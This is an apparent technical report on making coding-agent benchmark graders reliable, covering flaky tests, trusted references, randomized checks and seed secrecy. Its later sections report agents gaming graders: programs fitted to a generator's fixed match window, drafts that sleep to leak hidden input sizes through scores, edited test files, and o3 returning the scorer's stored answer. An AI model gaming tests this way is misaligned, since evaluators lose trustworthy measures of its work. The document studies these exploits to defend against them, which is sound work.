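An atomic addition is one that other threads can't interrupt, so no number gets lost, but the order of the additions still varies. Hash order varies in Python because, by default, Python changes how it hashes text each time a program starts.

A parallel version of the search task can give different outputs on different runs because of a real error. Suppose the list is [3, 8, 5, 9], K is 4, and two threads search half the list each. A program that returns whichever match it finds first gives the correct answer, (1, 8), on some runs and a wrong one, (2, 5), on others. A correct version waits for both threads and keeps the match with the lower position.

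Houlamy and colleagues found one candidate whose verdict depended on timing. They graded the same files with a benchmark's original grader and with SplitBench, 1,374 times in all, and the two disagreed 18 times. In 12 cases, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used. In five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. In the last case, parts of that candidate ran at the same time and did not always finish in the same order, so the same files could pass on one run and fail on the next.

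One in 1,374 is probably an underestimate, because each comparison ran the candidate only once under each grader. A program that passes 99% of the time would get the same verdict both times in 98% of such comparisons.

Ding and colleagues looked for unstable verdicts with more repetitions. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and keeps a record of how each version scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reran 1,929 of these evaluations three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor:

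| Comparison | Evaluations affected |
|---|---|
| The three runs with four processors disagree | 2 |
| Majority verdict changes with a quarter of a processor | 2, the same ones |
| Reruns disagree with the archived verdict | 23 |
| Majority verdict changes after rebuilding the container images | 16 |

Changes in the environment altered far more verdicts than chance did. Of the 23 disagreements with the archive, seven followed a change to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated reruns couldn't reach. The other seven, all on one task, have no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. None of the changes affected which agent version did best.

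These results come from fixed tests on 200 tasks in one benchmark, so they provide little evidence about how stable parallel programs are on fresh inputs. Six runs also have only about a 6% chance of exposing a case that fails 1% of the time. None of the 11,574 runs timed out, but machine load might have mattered more if the time limits had been tight.

An agent's multi-step behavior also varies between runs, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) separates this variation from flaky tests. In Houlamy and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 118 of 180 tasks in one run under SplitBench and 125 in the next, because it solved each task from scratch both times. An evaluator has to regrade the same files to find out how much variation comes from the grading.

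### What a retry costs

Even a low flake rate causes many false rejects when a program has to pass every case. If each of 200 cases has a 0.1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the program, a correct program fails the run with probability 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. With 1,000 cases, it fails 63% of the time. An evaluator who adds cases to catch rare errors therefore also has to make each case more stable. To keep the chance of a false reject below 1% in a run of 1,000 cases, the flake rate has to be about 0.001% or less.

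The obvious remedy is to rerun a failed program. The table compares several retry rules for three programs in a 200-case run. The first is the correct program with a flake rate of 0.1%. The second is always wrong on the same inputs and has a 5% chance of passing a run. The third has a timing error that randomly produces a wrong answer in 1% of cases.

| Rule | Correct program fails | Wrong program passes | Program with the timing error passes |
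|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 18% | 5% | 13% |
| One retry of the whole run, with new inputs | 3% | almost 10% | 25% |
| One failed case allowed | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| One retry of each failed case, on the same input | 0.02% | 5% | 98% |

Repeating the whole run with new inputs also gives wrong programs another chance to pass, as any extra submission does. Repeating only the failed case on the same input avoids this and nearly eliminates false rejects. But it hides almost every timing error, because a program that fails 1% of the time usually passes the second time. No retry rule can separate an accidental failure from a timing error in the candidate, since both look the same from outside, so the grader has to find out what caused the failure.

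In SplitBench, a candidate fails the case if it crashes, runs out of time or returns malformed data. Only a failure of the grading infrastructure, such as the container software, voids the attempt. This rule can fail a correct program that runs too slowly on a busy machine, but without it a candidate could be written to crash whenever it had no answer and get another try. To make unfair timeouts less likely, the evaluator can time the reference on the same machine and allow the candidate several times as long.

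SplitBench also stores the candidate's outputs and compares them deterministically. If rerunning the comparison on the stored outputs changes the verdict, the grader has a bug.

Ding and colleagues also reran 112 patches that SWE-bench Pro's official grading had rejected. One passed a single run and failed the rest, so a rule that accepts any pass would have accepted it. Nine others passed every rerun. The grading environment may have caused those nine rejections, though the study did not look for the cause.

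### Making runs repeatable and measuring the noise

The grader can often remove the variation before grading by fixing Python's hash seed, setting the clock to a known time and giving the candidate a random seed as part of its input. This random seed must be unrelated to the secret one that generates the inputs. Fixing the seed makes the candidate repeatable but doesn't make its samples match the reference's, because two correct programs can use the same random numbers in a different order. Limiting the candidate to one thread also makes it more stable, but hides the timing errors that users would run into.

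Running the reference twice on the same input shows how much variation remains. If the outputs differ, exact comparison can't work, and the tolerance has to be larger than the difference. In one KernelBench task, the reference is a neural network that reads a sequence of 512 steps and starts from a random state, so the task has no single right output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a version that starts from zeros, and it passed because the effect of the starting state fades to less than 0.001 by the last step. Zhang and colleagues' manual review counted it among four wrong programs, though they call it borderline. Running the reference twice and checking for any difference at all could have revealed the problem before any model attempted the task.

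Budanaz and colleagues apply a similar test to the candidate. They run it twice on a public input, and both outputs have to be correct. The largest difference between the two must also stay below

30 × ε × √ℓ × max|x₁|

where x₁ is the first output. The factor of 30 comes from the tests of LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra. For operations that add nothing up, the limit is 0.00036% of the largest value, about 280 times stricter than the relative tolerance of 0.1%. It can therefore expose a timing error whose effect is too small for the ordinary comparison. For a sum of a million terms, the limit is 0.36%, and the check adds little. It also uses only two runs, so if an error appears in 1% of runs, the check has only about a 2% chance of catching it.

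Repeating an input many times makes an intermittent error easier to catch, since an error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. But running 100 different inputs usually works just as well, because each input is another run of the program, and different inputs can also expose ordinary errors. Repetition is most useful for finding out why a case failed and for catching timing errors that occur only on particular inputs.

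### Testing random outputs

If the task asks for random results, the grader has to compare distributions. Suppose a program should return 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. In 10,000 calls, a correct program returns about 3,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 46. If the grader accepts 2,849 to 3,151 ones, a correct program fails about 0.1% of the time. A program that returns 1 with probability 0.32 passes about 15% of the time. If the grader makes 40,000 calls and sets the range so that a correct program still fails 0.1% of the time, that program almost never passes.

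Each statistical test is flaky by design. If a run contains 200 of them, each with a 0.1% chance of failing a correct program, a correct program will fail at least one about 18% of the time. The evaluator should choose an acceptable false reject rate for the whole run and divide it among the tests. For a 1% rate overall, each of the 200 tests can have a rate of about 0.005%.

Besides counting ones, the grader has to check how often one value follows another. A program that endlessly repeats three ones and seven zeros outputs exactly the right share of ones but isn't random.

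A sequential test can save calls by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. After each result, it compares how likely the results so far would be if the program were acceptable and if it were not. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this method to AI agents whose behavior varies between runs. An evaluator could also use it on randomized programs, and would reject an obviously wrong one after a few hundred calls.

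### Setting aside unstable cases

Finally, the evaluator can remove cases that are unstable for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Reading the test code does not reliably identify them. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) concludes that test code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky, and that some detectors scored well only because of shortcuts in the benchmarks. It proposes estimating how likely a test is to fail in the environment where it runs. Language models can also classify the same test inconsistently. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), repeating the same question changed up to 25% of the models' answers.

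Flakiness matters more when agents write the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones contain code patterns that can make results vary between runs, although not every such test is flaky.

A more direct method is to run the reference several times on each case before grading and drop the cases where it fails or gives different outputs. Ding and colleagues suggest a similar screen after a problem in their own study. A reference solution crashed in one of three runs, and the same intermittent crash caused two of the agents' patches to fail. They had decided in advance that the reference must pass every time, so they called that part of the study inconclusive.

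Running the reference ten times has a 97% chance of catching a case that fails 30% of the time, but only a 10% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time. Screening therefore removes most cases that fail often but leaves most that fail rarely. It also changes what the score covers. For example, the remaining cases may involve less parallel code. The evaluator should report how many cases the screen removed.

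The grader should decide which cases to drop based only on the reference's behavior. If it also dropped cases where the candidate was unstable, a candidate could return random answers whenever it couldn't solve a case, and the grader would drop those cases instead of counting them as failures.

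## Where a trusted reference comes from, what it costs and how it errs

The calculations so far assume that the reference is right on every draw. An evaluator can write the reference, use software that already exists, or have a language model write it:

| Source | Labour | Running cost per draw | Reason to trust it | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow, simple program for the task | hours to days of writing and checking | high for large inputs | a person can read all of it | misread requirements, boundary cases |
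| An established library | a few lines that call it | low | many people use it and report bugs | conventions that differ from the task's |
| An existing program | a wrapper that feeds it inputs | start-up time plus a normal run | years of use | behavior that contradicts the specification |
| A previous release | building the old version | about the same as the original program | its users depend on it | old bugs that a correct candidate fixes |
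| Model-written code that people or tests have vetted | little writing, hours of vetting | depends on the code | only the vetting | mistakes that other models also make |

For the search task, the short loop from the first section is a good reference. It is slow, but anyone can check it by reading it. Budanaz and colleagues similarly require only one NumPy program and a manifest to add a routine to their benchmark, so there is only one program to check. However, the C and Fortran versions are derived from that program and inherit its mistakes, so comparing the three would not reveal them.

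Simple programs can be too slow for large inputs. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, which take a minute or more in plain Python but well under a second in a numerical library. KernelBench uses PyTorch as its reference. Zhang and colleagues give PyTorch's running time for three of its problems, and the slowest takes 4.3 milliseconds, so running it on a thousand draws would take a few seconds. If several candidates share a seed, the grader can run the reference once per draw and reuse the stored outputs.

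An existing program is an especially good reference when the task is to reproduce it. Houlamy and colleagues mention MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behavior. In that case the original program is right by definition, even where it has bugs. If the task is instead to implement a written specification, any difference between the reference program and the specification can lead to a wrong verdict.

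A previous release works as a reference for tasks that should leave the output unchanged, such as making a library faster. It can't be used to check new features, because it doesn't have them. For a bug fix, the previous release gives the wrong output on the inputs that trigger the bug.

Model-written references are cheap to produce, but they still need to be checked. *Reliability via N-version programming? (2026)* notes that N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs.

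### What people and agents have spent

In a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a moderately complex program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On average, the students spent 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 hours designing and writing the program, and 26.6 hours debugging and testing it. At 60 euros an hour, the total of 47.7 hours would cost about 2,900 euros.

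A professional might need less time, but a reference needs more checking than these programs got. Only six of the 27 passed all of the million tests. The researchers' own reference program had already run on several million test cases in an earlier study, and after translating it into Pascal, they reviewed the code in an extensive walkthrough.

For numerical routines, the reference can take less work than the inputs. Budanaz and colleagues had to repair the inputs of 201 routines they adapted. These included all 182 routines adapted from TSVC-2 and PolyBench, two suites that had run on fixed arrays and checked only a checksum of the output. Only 19 of the other 312 adapted routines (6%) needed repairs. An evaluator who reuses an old test suite should therefore expect to spend time on its inputs even if its programs are correct. Budanaz and colleagues also report 4 to 8 person-hours for each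 of three plugins, but these extend the framework and are not references.

Houlamy and colleagues give detailed costs for a different job, moving existing tests behind a trusted grader. One AI agent rewrote the grading of each task, a second looked for problems, and the two repeated this until the second approved. They converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median of about $10 and just under two hours each. The total was about $3,000, so the mean was nearly $17, and some tasks must have cost far more than the median. These figures leave out the agents that coordinated the work, later revisions when the rules changed, and the time people spent writing the prompts and rules.

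This is much less work than writing a new reference. The tests already contained the expected answers, so the agents only had to separate the code that runs the candidate from the code that judges it. Fresh inputs don't come with expected answers, so the reference has to compute them.

Even so, the reviewing agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions. Most involved the record of differences from the original grading, or grading that was stricter or more lenient than the original. At least two faulty conversions still passed review. An evaluator who has a model write a new reference should expect several rounds of review too.

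### Verdicts from a wrong reference

Suppose the reference for the search task wrongly accepts elements equal to K. For the list [4, 8] and K = 4, the right answer is (1, 8), but this reference returns (0, 4):

| Candidate's answer | Verdict with a correct reference | Verdict with this reference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8), correct | pass | fail, a false reject |
| (0, 4), the same mistake | fail | pass, a false accept |
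| (−1, −1), another mistake | fail | fail |

When the outputs differ, the grader cannot tell which program is wrong. Someone has to work out the right answer independently.

Like flaky cases, rare errors in the reference add up over many draws. If the reference is wrong on 0.04% of draws, a correct candidate fails a 300-draw test 11% of the time and a 1,000-draw test 33% of the time.

False rejects leave evidence. If several unrelated candidates return the same output on an input and the reference returns a different output, either the reference is wrong or the candidates share a mistake, so that input is worth checking by hand. When a candidate and the reference share a mistake, the false accept looks like any other pass.

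Some reference errors show up before any agent attempts the task. Houlamy and colleagues excluded two of the 202 tasks because the benchmark's own solution failed the benchmark's tests. Zhang and colleagues ran every KernelBench reference on all four versions of its inputs and dropped 2 of the 1,000 combinations because the reference crashed or produced infinities or "not a number" values. Dropping such a case is right if the input is invalid, but if the input is valid, the evaluator should fix the reference, because dropping the case leaves the candidate untested on that kind of input.

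### Independent programs that fail together

An evaluator can check a reference for errors by comparing its outputs with those of a second, independently written program. If each program is wrong on one input in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on one input in a million.

Engineers have applied this idea in N-version programming to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson describe related systems that use two versions. In the flap controls of the Airbus A310, a large difference between the two outputs disconnects the system, and backup procedures take over. A Swedish railway system switched its signals to red when its two versions disagreed. Both systems can respond safely to a disagreement without anyone knowing which version is wrong.

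Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine wrote programs from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true or false values, ending with the decision to launch.

Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used different tests for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They also gave every programmer the same function for comparing real numbers, so that rounding differences wouldn't look like failures. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference's.

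Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the other four on more than 99%. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If errors were independent, such an input would appear in only about one in 50,000 experiments of this size, even if all 21 programs with failures had been wrong on 1% of inputs. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level.

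Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The original paper cites a report that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had common faults.

Programmers don't have to copy from each other to make the same mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's model of multi-version software explains this by assuming that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The probability that two independently written versions both fail on a random input is then

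E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs make half of all versions fail and that the rest cause no failures. A version then fails on 0.05% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000.

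### Do coding agents make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. Each of 69 configurations, which combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, wrote one program from the original specification. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

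More than one program failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they occurred across different agent systems and languages.

Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures.

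These totals also suggest that the errors cluster. The 5,452 groups that failed must have failed on about 416 inputs each, nearly all of the 429 inputs with shared failures. This would happen if about 18 of the 48 programs had the same fault. Any group containing at least two of those 18 would then get the same inputs wrong, and there are 5,406 such groups.

If this estimate is right, a reference and a candidate picked at random from the 48 would share the fault about one time in seven. The candidate would then be wrong on about 400 inputs in a million, and comparing it with the reference would catch none of these errors. The acceptance test offers little protection, since a program with that error rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

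When an evaluator has three model-written references, checking their disagreements by hand is safer than taking a majority vote. On the same estimate, the majority is wrong in 31% of groups of three. In most of these groups the third program is right, so the programs disagree and a check can find the fault. All three programs share the fault in only about 5% of groups. The checking should not take long, because a single fault can explain hundreds of disagreements.

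If a disagreement comes from an ambiguous specification, the evaluator has to clarify the task, not just correct the reference. Otherwise, candidates that chose the other reasonable reading will fail. Ron and colleagues tested their reference with 82 unit tests, but a program can still count as wrong in their results only because it interprets an ambiguous specification differently from the reference.

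All of this evidence concerns one specification, so the share of common errors could be quite different for other tasks. Two further studies are designed to be broader. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement (2026)* compares large pools of model-written programs with human-written ones, using Eckhardt and Lee's model and a later extension. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code (2026)* separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. These need separate measures because two programs can look quite different and still misread the specification in the same way.

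### Three references that always return zero

A reference can follow its task exactly and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose operations always cancel out, so the right answer is zero for every input:

| Problem | Last steps of the calculation | Why the result is zero | PyTorch's running time | Speedup from returning zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | normalize the values in each group, then average everything | normalizing subtracts the average | 1.54 ms | 71 |
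| 80 | take the largest value in each row, then subtract the row's average | each row now has one value, which equals its average | 0.386 ms | 34 |
| 83 | replace positive values with 0, then negative values with 0 | nothing else is left | 4.27 ms | 235 |

GPT-5.5 recognized all three cases and returned zeros directly. No comparison on fresh inputs can reject these programs, because they are correct. The fault is in the tasks, which were supposed to measure how well a model writes fast GPU code.

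Including these three problems would have raised GPT-5.5's mean speedup in this group from 0.85 to about 0.98.

To find such tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran each reference with three seeds on all four versions of the inputs and looked for outputs that never changed. Using only the standard inputs would have flagged too many tasks. Some deep networks, for example, give nearly constant outputs on those inputs but not on rescaled ones.

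A reference whose output is only nearly constant can also let wrong code pass. Code that ignores its input still passes Zhang and colleagues' check on the 14 KernelBench problems mentioned earlier, and at least 11 of those are not among the three constant ones. Their outputs probably vary by less than the tolerance. An evaluator can test for this by giving the comparator the reference's outputs for two different draws. If the comparator accepts most such pairs as equal, the task needs different inputs or a stricter tolerance.

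### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Sometimes the grader can check an answer with far less work than it takes to compute one. Suppose the task is to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, and the candidate returns C. In Freivalds' check, the grader picks a random vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

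If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is a sum that includes D_ij × r_j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_ij, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. The check therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. After k rounds with independent random vectors, that probability is at most 2^−k.

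For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the candidate returns 51 instead of 50, two of the four possible vectors expose it:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

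Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB in the standard way takes n³. For n = 4,096, 20 rounds take about one sixty-eighth as many multiplications and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. This bound applies only to the product being checked, not to the candidate's results on other inputs. The grader must choose r after the candidate has finished, because a program with access to r could return a wrong matrix that passes.

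The check is less precise than a direct comparison on floating-point numbers. If the entries of A and B are random numbers between 0 and 1 and n = 4,096, a typical entry of the product is about 1,000 and each entry of Cr is about 2 million. With a relative tolerance of 0.1%, a direct comparison catches an error of 10 in one entry, but the check misses it because it allows a difference of about 2,000. The grader can avoid this by using whole numbers and exact arithmetic, as with the long sums in the previous section.

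### Relations between outputs

A grader can also run the candidate on two related inputs and check whether the outputs fit together. Earlier, the example was adding 10 to K and to every element of the list. Two other relations for the search task expose errors that random tests often miss:

| Second input | What the second output should be | A wrong program it exposes | A wrong program it misses |
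|---|---|---|---|
| Same list, with K set to the value just found | a later position, or no match | one that accepts elements equal to K | one that reads only the first 50 elements |
| Same K, with 50 smaller values added at the front | the same value, 50 positions later | one that reads only the first 50 elements | one that accepts elements equal to K |

On every list with a match, the first relation exposes a program that accepts elements equal to K, because the second search contains a tie. The new input is what makes the relation effective, and a reference run on that input would expose the error too. An evaluator who has a reference can therefore still use relations to find better inputs.

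Checking relations without a reference can miss very simple errors. For example, a program that always reports no match satisfies both relations in the table. The evaluator can catch this program by running it on the lists described earlier that contain one planted match. Planting the match determines the right answer, so no reference is needed, but this works only for the kinds of input the evaluator can build this way.

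### Round trips

If a task is to write a compressor and a decompressor, the grader can compress random data, decompress the result and compare it with the original. This check needs no reference and little labour, since the input is the expected output. It runs each program once.

A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged would pass a round-trip test, so the grader must also check the size of the compressed data. The grader has to run the two programs in separate environments. Otherwise, the compressor could save the original in a hidden file and return a few bytes, and the decompressor could read that file. Mistakes in the two programs can also cancel out. If both use the wrong byte order for numbers, the round trip works, but no other software can read the compressed files.

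For a standard format, the evaluator can solve this last problem by pairing each of the agent's programs with an established library. The library decompresses the output of the agent's compressor, and the agent's decompressor decompresses the library's output. The second test covers only files that the library produces, but other valid files may use parts of the format that the library never uses. Round trips also don't show how the decompressor handles damaged files.

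### When a full reference is worth its price

If a suitable library or existing program is available, the evaluator should normally use it, because it costs little more than any substitute. Writing a new reference is worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong passes:

extra cost of the reference < W × (f_s − f_r) × L

Here W is the number of wrong candidates the grader will judge, f_s and f_r are the shares of them that pass with the substitute and with the reference, and L is the cost of passing one wrong candidate. The reference's extra cost includes that of any false rejects its errors would cause.

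Suppose a reference takes 48 hours to write and a round-trip test takes 4. At 60 euros an hour, the reference costs 2,640 euros more. Suppose also that the grader will judge 500 wrong candidates, and that 10% of them would pass the round-trip test but 2% would pass with the reference. The reference then prevents 40 wrong passes, so it is worth writing if each wrong pass costs more than 66 euros.

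The evaluator can estimate f_s and f_r by running both checks on programs known to be wrong, as in an audit of a generator. L is harder to estimate. A few wrong passes may hardly matter in a published comparison of agents, but in training W can be very large and every wrong pass rewards the agent for a mistake, so a good reference is much easier to justify.

The evaluator can also combine the two. For a matrix task, a simple reference can check hundreds of small products element by element, while Freivalds' check covers the large ones.

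## Agents that read the generator or reach the seed

The error rates in the previous sections assume that the agent can't fit its program to the inputs it will face. Whether that is true depends on what the agent knows:

| What the agent knows | What still protects the grade | What restores protection |
|---|---|---|
| The input format | everything the format leaves open | a generator that covers all valid inputs |
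| The generator's code | the seed, but only for things the generator varies | inputs that break the generator's patterns |
| Hints from practice scores | the final inputs, if they differ from the practice inputs | a separate seed for the final grade |
| The seed and the generator's code | nothing | a new seed |
| The expected outputs | nothing | keeping them where neither the agent nor its program can reach them |

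If the evaluator has published a generator's code, an agent may learn it without breaking into anything, either from the model's training data or from a website the agent is allowed to visit.

### The input format

No agent can write a program without knowing its input format, which for the search routine is a list of numbers and a threshold K. An agent could still gamble, for example, that every number will be positive and write a program that works only in that case. That program fails if the generator also produces negative numbers.

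An agent can sometimes guess what the generator produces without seeing its code. Many random-number libraries return values between 0 and 1 by default, so an agent might have guessed the range of KernelBench's inputs. The defence is a generator that covers the full range of inputs the task statement allows.

It's better to publish the rules for valid inputs in full and keep only the sampled inputs secret. A vague format might make the inputs harder to guess, but it would mostly hurt honest agents, because an agent that isn't told to expect decimals may write a program that crashes on them.

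### A match that was always in the same part of the list

The search task used as an example throughout is called ext_break_capture in Budanaz and colleagues' benchmark, where it led to the clearest known case of agents exploiting a generator. Agents working on the task could read an input generator that put exactly one match in each list, always between 40% and 70% of the way through. Nothing in the task requires this. Some agents wrote programs that work like this one:

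```
def first_above(a, K):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(int(0.4 * n), int(0.7 * n)):   # the window
        if a[i] > K:
            return i, a[i]
    for i in range(n):                            # the whole list
        if a[i] > K:
            return i, a[i]
    return -1, -1
```

The program is correct on every list this generator can produce. It is also fast, because it skips the first 40% of the list. On average, it reads 15% of the elements before it finds the match, while an ordinary loop reads 55%.

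It goes wrong when there is one match before the window and another inside it. With K = 4 and ten elements, the window covers positions 4 to 6:

| List | Correct answer | Window-first program |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 9, 2, 0, 3, 1] | (5, 9) | (5, 9) |
| [1, 8, 2, 3, 1, 9, 2, 0, 3, 1] | (1, 8) | (5, 9) |

Seven of Qwen3.8-27B's 12 final answers to the task used this shortcut, as did five of Kimi-K2.7's nine. None of OSS-120B's 15 did, so an evaluator who had tried out the generator only with OSS-120B would not have seen the problem.

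A secret seed could not have stopped these programs, because they use a pattern that all the draws share. In a list of a million elements, the seed hides which of 300,000 positions holds the match, but the program relies only on the match being in one of them.

The programs failed because the benchmark graded them with a different generator, which agents could not read. This generator plants a second, earlier match in every list. The grader rejected 35 of the 84 graded answers to this task, 33 of them because of the earlier match. These 33 may include honest mistakes as well as window-first programs. For example, a parallel search that returns whichever match it finds first is always right if the list has only one match.

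In later runs with the private generator, all seven answers were correct, with speedups of 2.6x to 56x. This is weak evidence that agents have stopped using the shortcut, because if a third of answers still used it, as before, there would be a 6% chance that all seven were correct.

Moving the single match around would not have been enough to expose the error:

| Lists the generator produces | Window-first program is correct | Elements it reads, on average | Elements a loop reads, on average |
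|---|---|---|---|
| One match, inside the window | always | 15% | 55% |
| One match, anywhere | always | 59% | 50% |
| One match before the window and one inside it | never | | |

When a list has exactly one match, at any position, the shortcut makes the program slower than a loop, so an agent has no reason to use it. But a program that already contains the shortcut still passes. The error shows up only on lists with more than one match.

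An evaluator can find such patterns before an agent does by generating a thousand inputs and recording simple facts about each, such as its length, the number of matches, the position of the first match and the signs of the values. If a fact is the same for every input and the task doesn't guarantee it, the generator needs to produce inputs where it differs.

An agent can help with this search. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) suggests adding information about the tests to the prompt before a benchmark's release, to see whether agents succeed more often than expected. He also suggests telling agents outright to hack the task. He automated this second check for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and it informed an audit of five public benchmarks that found over 15% of tasks hackable. An evaluator could likewise give an agent the generator's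 code and ask it for a wrong program that passes.

### Hints from practice scores

An agent that can't read the generator may still learn about the inputs from the scores of its drafts. One of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks calculates each element of a list from the element K places earlier. If K is 0, the elements are independent. If K is 1, they form a single chain, each depending on the one before, and if K is large, they form many chains that can run in parallel. The grader times the program with several values of K and a secret list length. An agent that knew these values could write fast code for them alone.

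In one run, Qwen3.8-27B tried to find the hidden values using the sleeping programs mentioned earlier. Its drafts slept for a time calculated from K and the list length, so that it could work backwards from the reported speedup to those values.

This didn't help the agent, because the final grade uses inputs from a second secret seed. Its final program was about as fast as the baseline. Kimi-K2.7 instead wrote a program that runs the chains in parallel and splits up the work within each chain. That program was 34.6 times as fast as the baseline.

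The evaluator could also make the scores less informative. A speedup rounded to one of 16 levels carries at most 4 bits. A list length between 1 and 65,536 takes 16 bits to describe, so the agent would need at least four calls to learn it. But rounding only slows the agent down, and it makes the scores less useful for honest work. Checking for sleeping code doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a program can waste time in other ways. With the second seed, anything the agent learns about particular practice inputs is useless, however it learns it.

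However, both seeds feed the same generator. If the generator only ever used K = 0, 1 and 8, an agent could discover this from enough practice inputs and rely on it in the final grading. Budanaz and colleagues' scoring tool times drafts on only two inputs, and used only one in the published experiments, so an agent can't learn much about the pattern from it.

Repeated submissions to the final grade can leak information as well if the agent sees each result. Allowing only one submission prevents this.

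### A seed the agent can find or guess

Broad coverage doesn't help against an agent that has both the seed and the generator's code, because it can reproduce every draw.

If the seed is the time in seconds at which the grading run was set up, an agent that knows the day has only 86,400 values to try. It can recognize the right one if it has seen any input generated from the same seed, such as an example in the task statement. A random 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, too many to try. But some libraries accept only 32-bit seeds, and a computer can try all 4.3 billion or so of those if each attempt is quick. Examples and practice inputs should therefore come from seeds unrelated to the final one.

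A seed can also leak through a file, a log, or the command that started the grader. Budanaz and colleagues run agents without administrator rights and isolate them from other processes on the machine. An agent sees only its workspace, the routine it must optimize, and read-only files with the prompt and instructions.

It's safer not to generate all the draws from a single random sequence. Ordinary random-number generators are not designed to be unpredictable, so a program that handles many draws in one process might work out later inputs from earlier ones and prepare the answers between timed calls. To prevent this, the grader can give each draw its own seed:

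seed for draw n = H(secret seed, n)

Here H is a keyed cryptographic hash, so someone who learns the seed for draw 12 can't use it to calculate the secret seed or the seed for draw 13. The grader can also recreate any failing draw without generating the ones before it.

If the seed leaks, the evaluator can pick a new one and regrade the frozen files without rerunning any agent. A program that relied on stored answers will then almost certainly fail. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator has to regrade every candidate, including those from agents that probably never saw the old seed.

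When the seed is secret, outsiders have to trust the evaluator not to pick one that favours a particular agent. To address this, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the agents start and the seed itself after all of them have stopped, so that anyone can check that the two match. The seed has to be long and random, or an agent could find it by hashing guesses.

### Expected outputs within reach

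Neither a secret seed nor a broad generator helps if a program can read the expected output for the input it receives. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 submitted a program that found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated.

The evaluator has to hide the answers from both the agent and the program it writes. Bercovich warns that an agent can generally read any file in the environment's setup. Terminal-Bench therefore copies its test files in only after the agent has stopped. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends removing files and version histories that reveal solutions.

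These measures protect the answers while the agent works, but not necessarily during grading. If the candidate runs in the environment that now contains the test files, it can open them. File permissions help, but the grader then depends on every permission being right. Keeping the answers out of that environment is safer.

### How SplitBench keeps the answers outside

SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues mentioned earlier, treats the whole environment in which the candidate runs as if the candidate controlled it. Only the task's hidden data, such as expected answers, and a random run seed have to stay secret. A benchmark's author writes two trusted functions for each task. The first, `plan`, prepares the test cases, and the second, `judge`, decides whether a result is correct. For the search task, they could look like this:

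```
def plan(seed):
    rng = Random(seed)
    cases = []
    for n in range(300):
        a, K = draw_input(rng)
        cases.append(((a, K), reference(a, K)))
    return cases

def judge(expected, returned):
    return returned == list(expected)
```

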